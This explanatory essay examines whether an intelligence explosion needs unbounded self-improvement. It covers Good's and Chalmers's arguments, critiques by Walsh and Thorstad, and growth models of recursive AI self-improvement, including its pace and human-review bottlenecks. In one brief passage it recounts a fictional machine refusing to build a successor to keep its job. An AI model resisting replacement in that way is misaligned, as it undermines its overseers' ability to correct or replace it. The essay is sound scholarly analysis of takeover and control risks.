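# Does an intelligence explosion require unbounded self-improvement, and what would limit it?

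## What is the argument for an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines take over the work of designing machines, each generation builds a more capable one, and machine capability rises far beyond the human level in a short time. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones, with or without human participation. Recursive self-improvement can occur without an explosion if it is slow or stops after a few rounds. An explosion must quickly raise capability far beyond the human level, but it need not continue forever or make capability infinite.

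The classic statement of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. He set it out in a few sentences near the start of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper that is mostly about memory, meaning and how a brain-like machine might learn.

### Good's argument, step by step

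Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concludes directly from this that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He adds that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

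With the missing steps filled in, the reasoning runs like this:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
3. So the machine is a better designer of machines than any person.
4. The machine is itself a product of human design, so a better designer can improve on it.
5. The improved machine is a better designer still, so it can do the same again, and so on.
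6. Machines therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 4 is Good's unstated reason for thinking that the machine could outdo itself as well as its makers. It is plausible, though it assumes that the first machine can be improved and that a better designer could find out how. The argument depends more on step 5, which Good discusses even less. He only implies that the process repeats, through the word "explosion" and a remark in his introduction that "Later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines". When he makes the argument, he doesn't say how many rounds there would be, how large a gain each would bring, how long each would take or whether the series would ever end. He also declines to guess what principles the later machines would devise.

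How much repeated self-improvement must achieve depends on how capable the first machine is, and Good's definition sets that level very high. If the first machine already far surpasses everyone at everything, people are far behind before any self-improvement begins, and each round only widens the gap. Good thought that spending more money would achieve most of the progress to that level. He wrote that a machine of ordinary human ability would be a waste of funds. But if anyone could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that a machine at twice the cost would be ultraintelligent, though he gave no argument for that figure.

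His earlier version sets a lower bar. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) requires only a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, to start designing a better one. Much more of the gain in intelligence therefore has to come from machines repeatedly designing better machines. Good also expected a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones, because he thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near a "critical size". This reason concerns a threshold in usefulness, and it would hold even if machines were slow to design their successors.

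Another gap in Good's argument is that he compares his machine with individuals, "any man however clever". A machine could outdo each engineer in a firm and still fall short of the firm, let alone the whole industry of designers, suppliers and testers the firm relies on. For his argument to work, the machine, or some number of copies of it, must match what such a community does together, and Good does not discuss the difference. This matters for the sceptics who think that science depends on institutions.

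The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on machines being conscious, or on Good's forecast of when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and they offer the leading chess programs as a small example of goal-directed behaviour without consciousness. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, which counts against his judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, but not against his claim that such a machine would set off an explosion if it existed.

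### Who does the improving

Good's main case is a machine that designs a successor. The successor is a separate system, so the old machine can keep working or serve as a fallback while its makers test the new one. Good also considered a machine that edits itself, as the phrase "self-improvement" suggests. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that this would be no great obstacle, since the machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition".

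Actual AI development fits neither picture very well. In an AI laboratory, people and AI systems share the work. A researcher picks a problem, an AI system writes and runs the code, another system checks the output, and a person decides what to do with the result. Good expected a stage like this. He wrote that until the first ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship.

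*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers from 2024 to 2026, sorts such arrangements by who validates an improvement. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic signal, such as a set of software tests, scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Almost all of the work in the survey belongs to the middle group. This is weaker evidence about the leading AI companies than about published research, because outsiders know only what the companies choose to publish about their internal practice, as the survey acknowledges.

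Chen and colleagues also use the term "recursive self-improvement" more strictly than many writers do. They distinguish "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed external test, from "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Under the broader definition given at the start, both can count, so long as each improved system helps to build the next. That definition suits the explosion argument better because the argument's conclusion is about how capable the machines become and how fast, whether the gains come from one machine rewriting itself or from people and programs working together.

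The human share of the work affects the pace. If a person must approve each change and approval takes a week, each round will take at least a week, no matter how fast the machines are. Such a step is a bottleneck, which limits the speed of the whole process however much the other inputs grow.

### One turn of the loop

Whatever the arrangement, one turn of the loop goes roughly as follows. An existing AI system takes part in research that produces a change to some part of the technology. If a test shows that the change is an improvement, the improved system joins the next round of research. The time from a system's first use in research to the arrival of its improved successor is called the generation time, and it varies enormously depending on what is being changed.

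The quickest turns change only the software around a model, which engineers call the harness: the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, its stored notes, and the code that controls when it continues or stops. Because this is all ordinary text and code, an AI system can edit it, run the new version on a set of test problems, and keep the edit if the score goes up. A turn may take hours or days. Chen and colleagues cite the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine as examples of agents that rewrite their own code. They also note that changes to the harness accumulate, while the gain from revising a draft answer is lost when the task ends. Only lasting gains can feed the next round. The model inside the harness stays the same, however, so this loop can get more out of a given model but cannot replace it with a better one.

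Training a new model takes longer, usually months for a leading model. AI systems can write the training code, run small trial experiments, and generate problems and worked solutions for the new model to learn from. The developer then runs the full training process on a large cluster of chips and tests the result before deploying it. The gain is deeper because it goes into the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. But the gain depends on the quality of the training material and the scoring. Training a model on its own output requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which is easy when the problems have checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming, and much harder elsewhere.

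New chips take the longest. An AI system helps engineers lay out a faster processor, the engineers verify the design, a factory manufactures it, and a data centre installs it before anyone can train a better model on it. The whole sequence generally takes years. Faster thinking can shorten the design stage, but it does much less to speed up manufacturing, and a mistake found in the finished chip sends everyone back several steps.

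These loops are nested. Hundreds of harness revisions fit into the life of one model, and several models into the life of one generation of chips. How fast an explosion could go therefore depends partly on which loop the gains come from. It could be very quick if the software loops can greatly improve capability on existing chips, but if they soon run out of improvements, progress will be limited by how quickly new chips arrive.

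### What "singularity" means

Many writers call the intelligence explosion "the singularity". Muehlhauser and Salamon, for example, treat it and the "technological singularity" as the same thing. But "singularity" has at least three meanings, and an argument for one does not by itself support the others.

One meaning of "singularity" is a date beyond which prediction fails. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term in the 1980s, compared the coming change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. This is a claim about the limits of present-day forecasters, and it could be true after a single step to machines somewhat cleverer than people, without an intelligence explosion.

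In mathematics, a singularity of the kind relevant here is a point at which a quantity in an equation goes to infinity. Growth is singular in this sense if the modeled quantity passes every finite level before some finite date. Something that grows exponentially, such as by doubling every year, becomes enormous but is still finite on every date, so its growth is not singular. When a model of a real process produces an infinity, people usually infer that the model stops being accurate before that point.

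The remaining meaning is the arrival of superintelligence, that is, minds far more capable than any human mind. Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". He thought that without it, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

Recent usage is even looser. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, and Altman's remark is hard to test against the other two senses.

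### From Good to the present

Alan Turing expected machines to overtake people before Good did. In 1951 he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Good added a particular mechanism, machines that design machines.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described that mechanism mathematically. He assumed that machines could do the work of the whole computer science community, and found that under steady funding their capability would become infinite at a finite date, which he called the "infinity point". Vinge's 1993 essay, which quotes Good, brought the idea to a much wider public. The philosopher David Chalmers later turned it into a formal argument with numbered premises.

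Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "seed AI" for a system able to improve its own intelligence, including its architecture. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recast Good's argument as a question about returns on investment. A mind puts cognitive effort into improving cognition and can reinvest whatever ability it gains. The size of that return determines whether growth speeds up or dies away. This improved on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because it named a quantity that evidence might bear on. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the subject to a wider audience and emphasized control, asking how people might set the initial conditions so that they would survive an explosion.

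For most of this history, nobody had a working self-improvement loop to study. Chen and colleagues observe that parts of one are now ordinary engineering practice, with AI reportedly writing over 80 per cent of the code that the AI company Anthropic merged as of May 2026, although choosing which research problems to pursue remained a bottleneck. These parts do not establish that the whole loop would accelerate. Good's argument does not establish it either, because it assumes without examination that improvement would continue after the first improved machine. But his conclusion that machines would leave human intelligence far behind requires only a finite amount of improvement. The remaining questions are how much improvement it requires and what might stop the process before then.

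## Does the argument need improvement without limit?

Good did not say how long the improvement would have to continue. The fullest attempt to answer that question is Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), a philosophical paper that later critics often target. His central premise, as first stated, implies that machine intelligence can rise past every level. Chalmers drops this unboundedness premise almost immediately because he thinks the argument can do without it. He is right, but the weaker premise he replaces it with is still a substantial claim, and he gives little evidence for it.

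### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People will build AI before long.
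2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these loose timeframes to be cautious, and he adds that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

For premise 1, he argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries on his paper, he relies less on the evolutionary argument. Two of the commentators, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, had pointed out that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck, and that anyone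 able to wonder about it would be living in a place where it had evolved.

Premise 2 relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not an extendible method, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising. Chalmers expects that whoever trains a human-level system will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, and so get AI+.

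The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts this, because a system can become very good at a task without becoming any better at improving itself (*The Singularity May Never Be Near*, 2016). He observed that deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but human researchers still had to work out every improvement to deep learning. That observation is now dated, since AI systems write much of the code in AI research. His distinction between doing a task well and improving oneself still holds, and it matters even more for premise 3.

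Another critic, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that premise 2 needs only a small extension, from the human level to slightly above it. He expects more intelligent systems to find new methods on the way to superintelligence, rather than rely on a single one.

The explosion occurs in premise 3. Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI₁" and its maker, human or machine, "AI₀". AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some amount δ (delta). He defines each later machine as one that the previous machine created and that is more intelligent than it by at least δ. He assumes that whenever one machine in this series exists, the next will follow. Since AI₁ exists, AI₂ will follow, then AI₃, and so on by mathematical induction, and enough steps of at least δ will add up to superintelligence.

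Chalmers treats δ as a ratio and defines AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. This answers the possible objection that many equal steps could still fall short of AI++. The series passes 100 times human intelligence at the 49th step if each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and at the seventh if each is twice as intelligent.

Chalmers's argument that each machine can make a better one rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is 10 per cent more intelligent than AI₀, then the best machine AI₁ can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best AI₀ can design. Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument.

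An analogy with teaching makes the assumption easier to doubt. Chalmers reports that a teacher in one of his audiences proposed a "superteacher", who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe that. A teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain probably limits how far the process could go. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that engineers can enlarge a computer but not a pupil's brain. That difference is relevant, but it is a fact about machines that has to be added to the argument, because it doesn't follow from the argument's form.

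The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails, so he requires one that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also offers a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It needs an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and some correlation between that ability and the ones people care about, such as scientific reasoning, because otherwise machines could become superb programmers and remain mediocre at everything else.

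Finally, every line of the argument carries the proviso "absent defeaters". In his paper, Chalmers defines a defeater as something that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban, or a machine's not wanting a successor. A machine that lacks the ability is a counterexample to premise 3, so diminishing returns would refute the argument but a ban would not. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give a talk on the argument, complained in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the proviso means absent anything that may get in the way. That reading would make the conclusion nearly empty, but the paper's definition is narrower.

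Pigliucci's complaint still has some force, because Chalmers counts shortages of energy, money and other resources as defeaters. He admits in a footnote that they could equally count as a lack of ability. If a shortage of energy stopped the process halfway, Chalmers's conclusion would technically still hold, even though there would be no superintelligence.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Taken literally, premise 3 implies improvement without limit. If every machine can make one that is 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence eventually passes any level. Chalmers thinks the laws of physics rule this out, so he suggests limiting the premise to a certain class of systems and a modest number of generations, say 100. The ability doesn't have to amplify itself forever, as long as those generations are enough to reach superintelligence.

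Improvement without limit can mean three different things. Improvement has no ceiling if it eventually passes any level of capability anyone could name. It has no last cycle if every machine can make one that is at least slightly better. Generation time has no lower limit if the cycles can become as short as anyone likes.

An intelligence explosion requires only a finite gain in intelligence in a short time. It could therefore happen even if intelligence has a ceiling, the cycles of improvement eventually end, and there is a limit to how short they can get. The prediction that machines will always go on improving requires only that there be no last cycle. The prediction that they will become arbitrarily intelligent, given enough time, requires that there be no ceiling and, if each cycle brings only a finite gain, no last cycle. Singular growth requires both, and its cycles must also get shorter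 without limit, because infinitely many of them have to fit in before a finite date.

Chalmers gives an example that uses all three ideas. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first cycle takes two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many machines appear within four years, and both speed and intelligence go to infinity.

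Now suppose that no cycle can take less than a month, perhaps because of the time needed for testing. The infinity disappears, but a tenfold rise in intelligence still takes only 25 cycles at 10 per cent each, which now last about five and a half years in total instead of just under four. With a minimum of a year per cycle, the same rise would take 26 years. So a lower limit on cycle time does little to weaken the argument unless it is high enough to turn the explosion into a gradual change.

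### Endless improvement and sufficient improvement

Machines can keep improving forever and still never pass a certain level. Suppose that, on some scale of ability to design machines, humans are at 1 and superintelligence is at 10. If the first cycle adds 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, every machine makes a better one, but the level never passes 2 and so never reaches superintelligence.

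Walsh uses the same halving pattern to argue that an AI system might improve itself infinitely many times without ever more than doubling its intelligence. Endless improvement is therefore not sufficient for an explosion. That limit depends on the size of the first gain as well as on the halving. If the first cycle added 5 instead of 1/2, and each later gain were half the one before, the level would pass 10 after four cycles.

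McDermott had raised a similar objection four years before Walsh, arguing that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine must exceed the last by at least the fixed amount δ. This is correct, but if the real gains shrink, a machine will eventually be unable to produce a successor that is better by δ. The premise that the next machine always follows will then be false, so McDermott's objection applies to that premise instead of the logic. Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns is a 10 per cent increase followed by 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. Compounded forever, those increases would leave machines only about 21 per cent above where they started.

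Shrinking gains can still add up to a large improvement. Suppose a system starts at level 1, the first cycle adds 1, and each later gain is 10 per cent smaller than the one before (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on). The gains can never total more than 10, so the level can never pass 11, but it is above 7 after ten cycles and reaches 10 after 22. Superintelligence therefore does not require unbounded improvement.

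The argument also doesn't need the proportionality thesis, at least in this example. The first cycle raises the level by 100 per cent, the next by 45 per cent, the next by 28 per cent and the last of the 22 by about 1 per cent. The percentage gain falls with every cycle, but the process still produces the machines that Chalmers's conclusion predicts. His restricted premise, with its fixed δ for up to 100 generations, is therefore stronger than his conclusion requires.

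But the outcome is sensitive to the numbers. If each gain were 12 per cent smaller than the last, instead of 10 per cent, the ceiling would be about 9.3 and the machines would never reach 10. In general, if the first gain is g and each later gain is a fraction q of the one before, the ceiling is 1 + g/(1 − q). The argument succeeds only if that ceiling is greater than 10.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gives a different answer to Walsh. He says that diminishing returns do not always add up to a finite total, and cites the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows past every finite number. The mathematics is right, but a process can grow without limit and still be too slow to count as an explosion. A system that starts at 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 needs 12,366 cycles to reach 10, which would take over a thousand years at a month per cycle.

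| Gains, starting from a level of 1 | Ceiling | Cycles needed to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, then half the previous gain each time | 2 | never |
| 5, then half the previous gain each time | 11 | 4 |
| 1, then 12 per cent less each time | about 9.3 | never |
| 1, then 10 per cent less each time | 11 | 22 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on | none | 12,366 |

Yampolskiy adds that better machines might make increasingly important discoveries, so that returns would not diminish. He calls this "just as possible" as diminishing returns, but gives no evidence that the two are equally likely. His more useful point is that physical and theoretical limits may exist but be too far away to matter. His earlier paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), left open whether infinitely many improvements are possible, and the explosion argument does not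 require an answer to that question.

### Thorstad's stronger reading

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the argument needs a great deal of growth, though the growth can be finite. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), until machines far more intelligent than people control humanity's future. He disputes the claim that very fast growth would be sustained, and does not accuse the defenders of believing in infinite intelligence.

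Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow for what defenders of an intelligence explosion have in mind, which is why most of them assume something faster. He calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a model he takes from Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

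He compares such models with forecasts of world population. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. The comparison is a good warning against extending a curve indefinitely, but a less clear one against expecting large finite changes, because 11 billion is still about seven times the population of 1900. A sevenfold rise would fall a little short of superintelligence in the examples above.

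An intelligence explosion doesn't need sustained acceleration if "soon" means what Chalmers means by it, which is within "decades". A thousandfold increase in 20 years meets that standard and requires only a constant percentage growth rate. The series that reaches 10 after 22 cycles doesn't even need a constant rate. If each cycle takes three months, its growth slows throughout, but it still reaches 10 in five and a half years.

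Thorstad's reading becomes more accurate as the target rises. He quotes two defenders, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is 100 to 1,000 times the human level. A process that added a constant 1 per cycle would need 999 cycles to get from 1 to 1,000. Getting there quickly would require either enormous early gains or gains that kept growing with the level already reached. The second is close to what Thorstad describes. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how far above the human level superintelligence lies, and nobody has a scale of intelligence that would settle it.

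### The burden of proof

Thorstad begins by arguing that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before anyone looks at the particular evidence for them, require extraordinary evidence. He argues that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is such a claim, so its defenders have to show much more than that it is physically possible or that a few considerations support it. Until they do, he thinks people should give it a low probability.

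The principle is sound, but its effect depends on the starting probability. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 1 per cent chance, then finds evidence that is ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The probability rises to about 9 per cent. Had it started at 10 per cent, the same evidence would have raised it to about 53 per cent. Thorstad's low starting probability applies to his demanding version of the hypothesis. A less demanding version is true whenever the demanding one is, and in other cases too, so it is at least as probable and its defenders need less evidence.

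Thorstad also goes further than this argument allows when he says that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". A lack of good evidence for a claim justifies low confidence in it, but near-certainty that it is false requires evidence against it. For that, he relies on his other reasons, such as the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the physical limits on hardware.

### Local evidence for a global claim

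His objection to the proportionality thesis is more damaging. Chalmers supports the thesis with a single comparison between Turing, who designed a computer, and an average human, who designs nothing of importance. He suggests that relatively small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design.

Thorstad replies that this evidence comes from one moment in the history of computing, while the claim covers a long process of self-improvement. The moment was also very favourable, because researchers had not yet made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. It is also not obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing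 and his contemporaries was small, or that his machines could design machines themselves.

This objection succeeds against the evidence Chalmers gives. Restricting the thesis to 100 generations shortens the range the evidence has to cover, but one example from before the process began still cannot cover it. Chalmers came close to conceding this in his reply. He said he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible, and that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the "structure of intelligence space". He added that he was disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on these.

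But the objection does not show that returns would fall too early. Every series in the table above, including those that reach 10, is compatible with returns diminishing at some point. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites him and agrees that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, but adds that nobody yet knows at what point frictions would slow the automation of AI research. Neither side can determine from the local evidence how far the gains would go before they faded, which is the question that matters.

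### The weak and strong hypotheses

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson (2025) reply to recent philosophical critics by distinguishing a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one. Both predict a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, but only the strong one depends on demanding assumptions about growth, of the kind that Thorstad attacks.

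Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the case for the weak version is much more forceful than the case for the strong one, that the objections to it are much less compelling, and that it is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version separately, with evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. Their reply to Thorstad is that the strong version, which he targets, is more plausible than he thinks, and that defenders of the argument don't need it.

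The claim about safety is reasonable, because many of the dangers of self-improvement do not depend on it lasting long. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that it could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside AI companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. Larger jumps between one model and the next could also deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A burst of progress that lasted a year and then stopped could have all these effects. But these dangers do not make such a burst more likely, and a hypothesis can be worrying without predicting an intelligence explosion.

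One can therefore reasonably question whether the weak version should be called a "singularity". Other writers distinguish weak from strong singularities differently. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. It attributes the strong definition to Good, but his claim was weaker. Under these definitions, a machine slightly more intelligent than people would be a weak singularity even if it never improved anything.

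The version that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend ties rapid progress to AI systems contributing to research, but that progress still need not go very far. If capability follows the halving series and each cycle takes a few weeks, it nearly doubles within months and then stalls. Those months might well be dangerous. This fits the position in *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which treats a short burst of "safety-relevant changes" as credible and the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable. It would be recursive self-improvement but not an intelligence explosion, because a doubling does not take machines as far beyond people as Good or Chalmers had in mind.

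The weak hypothesis deserves the name "intelligence explosion" only if the rapid progress takes machines far above the human level. Otherwise, the name encourages readers to treat evidence for a burst of progress as evidence for a much larger conclusion.

### Enough room and lasting returns

An explosion first needs enough room for intelligence to increase beyond the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence. Walsh agrees that we have no reason to think human intelligence is near a limit, but says we have just as little reason to think the limit must be far away. Chalmers has the stronger argument, because evolution had to build a brain that runs on food and fits through the birth canal, and these constraints don't apply to a data centre. This makes some room above the human level likely, but it doesn't show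 that there is enough for an explosion.

Some of the room for improvement may come from speed and numbers. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if its individual thoughts were no better than theirs, he argues, it would be many levels beyond any human being. Walsh objects that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. The dog is a poor comparison here because the geniuses could already do the work, and the being would only do it faster. But Walsh's point applies to problems that no number of human-level thinkers could solve.

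The returns also have to last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI systems being enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training. This is close to what Thorstad describes, and full automation of AI research does not guarantee it. There must also be a strong connection between making algorithms more efficient and gaining the abilities needed to find the next improvement. This requirement is related to the proportionality thesis but is narrower and easier to measure.

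An intelligence explosion could happen without self-sustaining acceleration. Companies could keep adding chips as returns declined, and large early gains could be enough even if growth slowed from the start. But a level far beyond human intelligence must be attainable, and the gains from successive cycles, even if they shrink, must add up to enough to reach it within a short time.

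## Which mathematical conditions separate an explosion from a fizzle?

An intelligence explosion requires large gains in a short time. Two opposing effects determine whether this happens. Better AI systems do more research, which speeds up progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Economists weigh these effects with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. The model has a sharp threshold between growth that keeps accelerating and growth that fades. This threshold matters less to the explosion argument than it might seem, because growth can still produce large gains before it fades, and even growth that heads toward infinity can take decades to become substantial.

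### The standard model

In the version that researchers apply to AI, the growing quantity is A, the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. Research raises A at this rate:

rate of progress = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

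λ describes duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice they repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating, so economists set λ at 1 or below. At 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 1.74. At 0.4, it multiplies the pace by only 1.32.

β describes ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a staff of constant size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. When β is above 0, that percentage falls as A rises. Each doubling of A cuts it by 24 per cent if β is 0.4, and by 43 per cent if β is 0.8. A constant staff therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. As Ord recounts, Jones explained the long exponential rise of technology by the growing number of people, which technology itself had made possible.

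AI changes what happens to L. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of labour is proportional to A, because doubling efficiency doubles the work the chips can do. Putting A in place of L gives:

rate of progress = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

The new constant k includes the number of chips. If p is above 1, each doubling of A more than doubles the rate of progress, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. p is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1.

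The fraction λ/β is the returns ratio, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort. If r is 2, one doubling of effort doubles efficiency twice, which quadruples the AI workforce and is more than enough for the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.5, the same doubling of effort adds only about 41 per cent to the workforce, which is not enough to double effort again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r, some above 1 and some below.

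In every column of the table, the model starts at A = 1 with a rate constant of 1 a year, so efficiency initially grows at 100 per cent a year.

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| r | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A after 1 year | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| A after 2 years | 56 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| A after 2.5 years | infinite | 12 | 5.7 |
| A after 10 years | none | 22,000 | 56 |

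When r is 2, the exact solution is A = (1 − 0.4t)^(−2.5), with t in years. The term in brackets reaches zero at 2.5 years, so A becomes infinite then. When r is 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + 0.4t)^2.5, which stays finite at all times.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the three regimes "self-sustaining acceleration", "knife-edge" and "fizzling out". But efficiency never stops rising in the process that fizzles out. It reaches 56 after ten years and 1,000 after 37, whereas the accelerating process passes 56 after two. Its growth rate falls from 100% to 20% a year by the tenth year.

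The last column also shows how efficiency would grow without the feedback, if β is 0.4 and a human staff of constant size does all the research, because the rate of progress is then proportional to A^0.6. If AI systems take over the research and λ is 0.8, efficiency instead follows the path that becomes infinite.

None of this supports the unboundedness premise, because the model assumes it. Diminishing returns in this formula keep slowing progress but can never halt it. Ord calls this a by-product of the simple power law and notes that more flexible equations can easily level off. He is also unsure whether anyone in the field believes capability will really become infinite. Researchers who use the model generally claim only that it fits some substantial part of the path.

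### What the two exponents leave out

A is a measure of efficiency, so a model in which A explodes describes a growing number of AI researchers of constant quality. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive. This is reasonable if the systems can already do every part of the research, but otherwise having more of them may not help much.

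Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading researcher. His alternative divides research into many tasks and tracks both efficiency, which is AI systems' output per unit of computing power on the tasks they can do, and capability, which is the share of tasks they can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become a bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks and the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, with the slower one limiting the pace.

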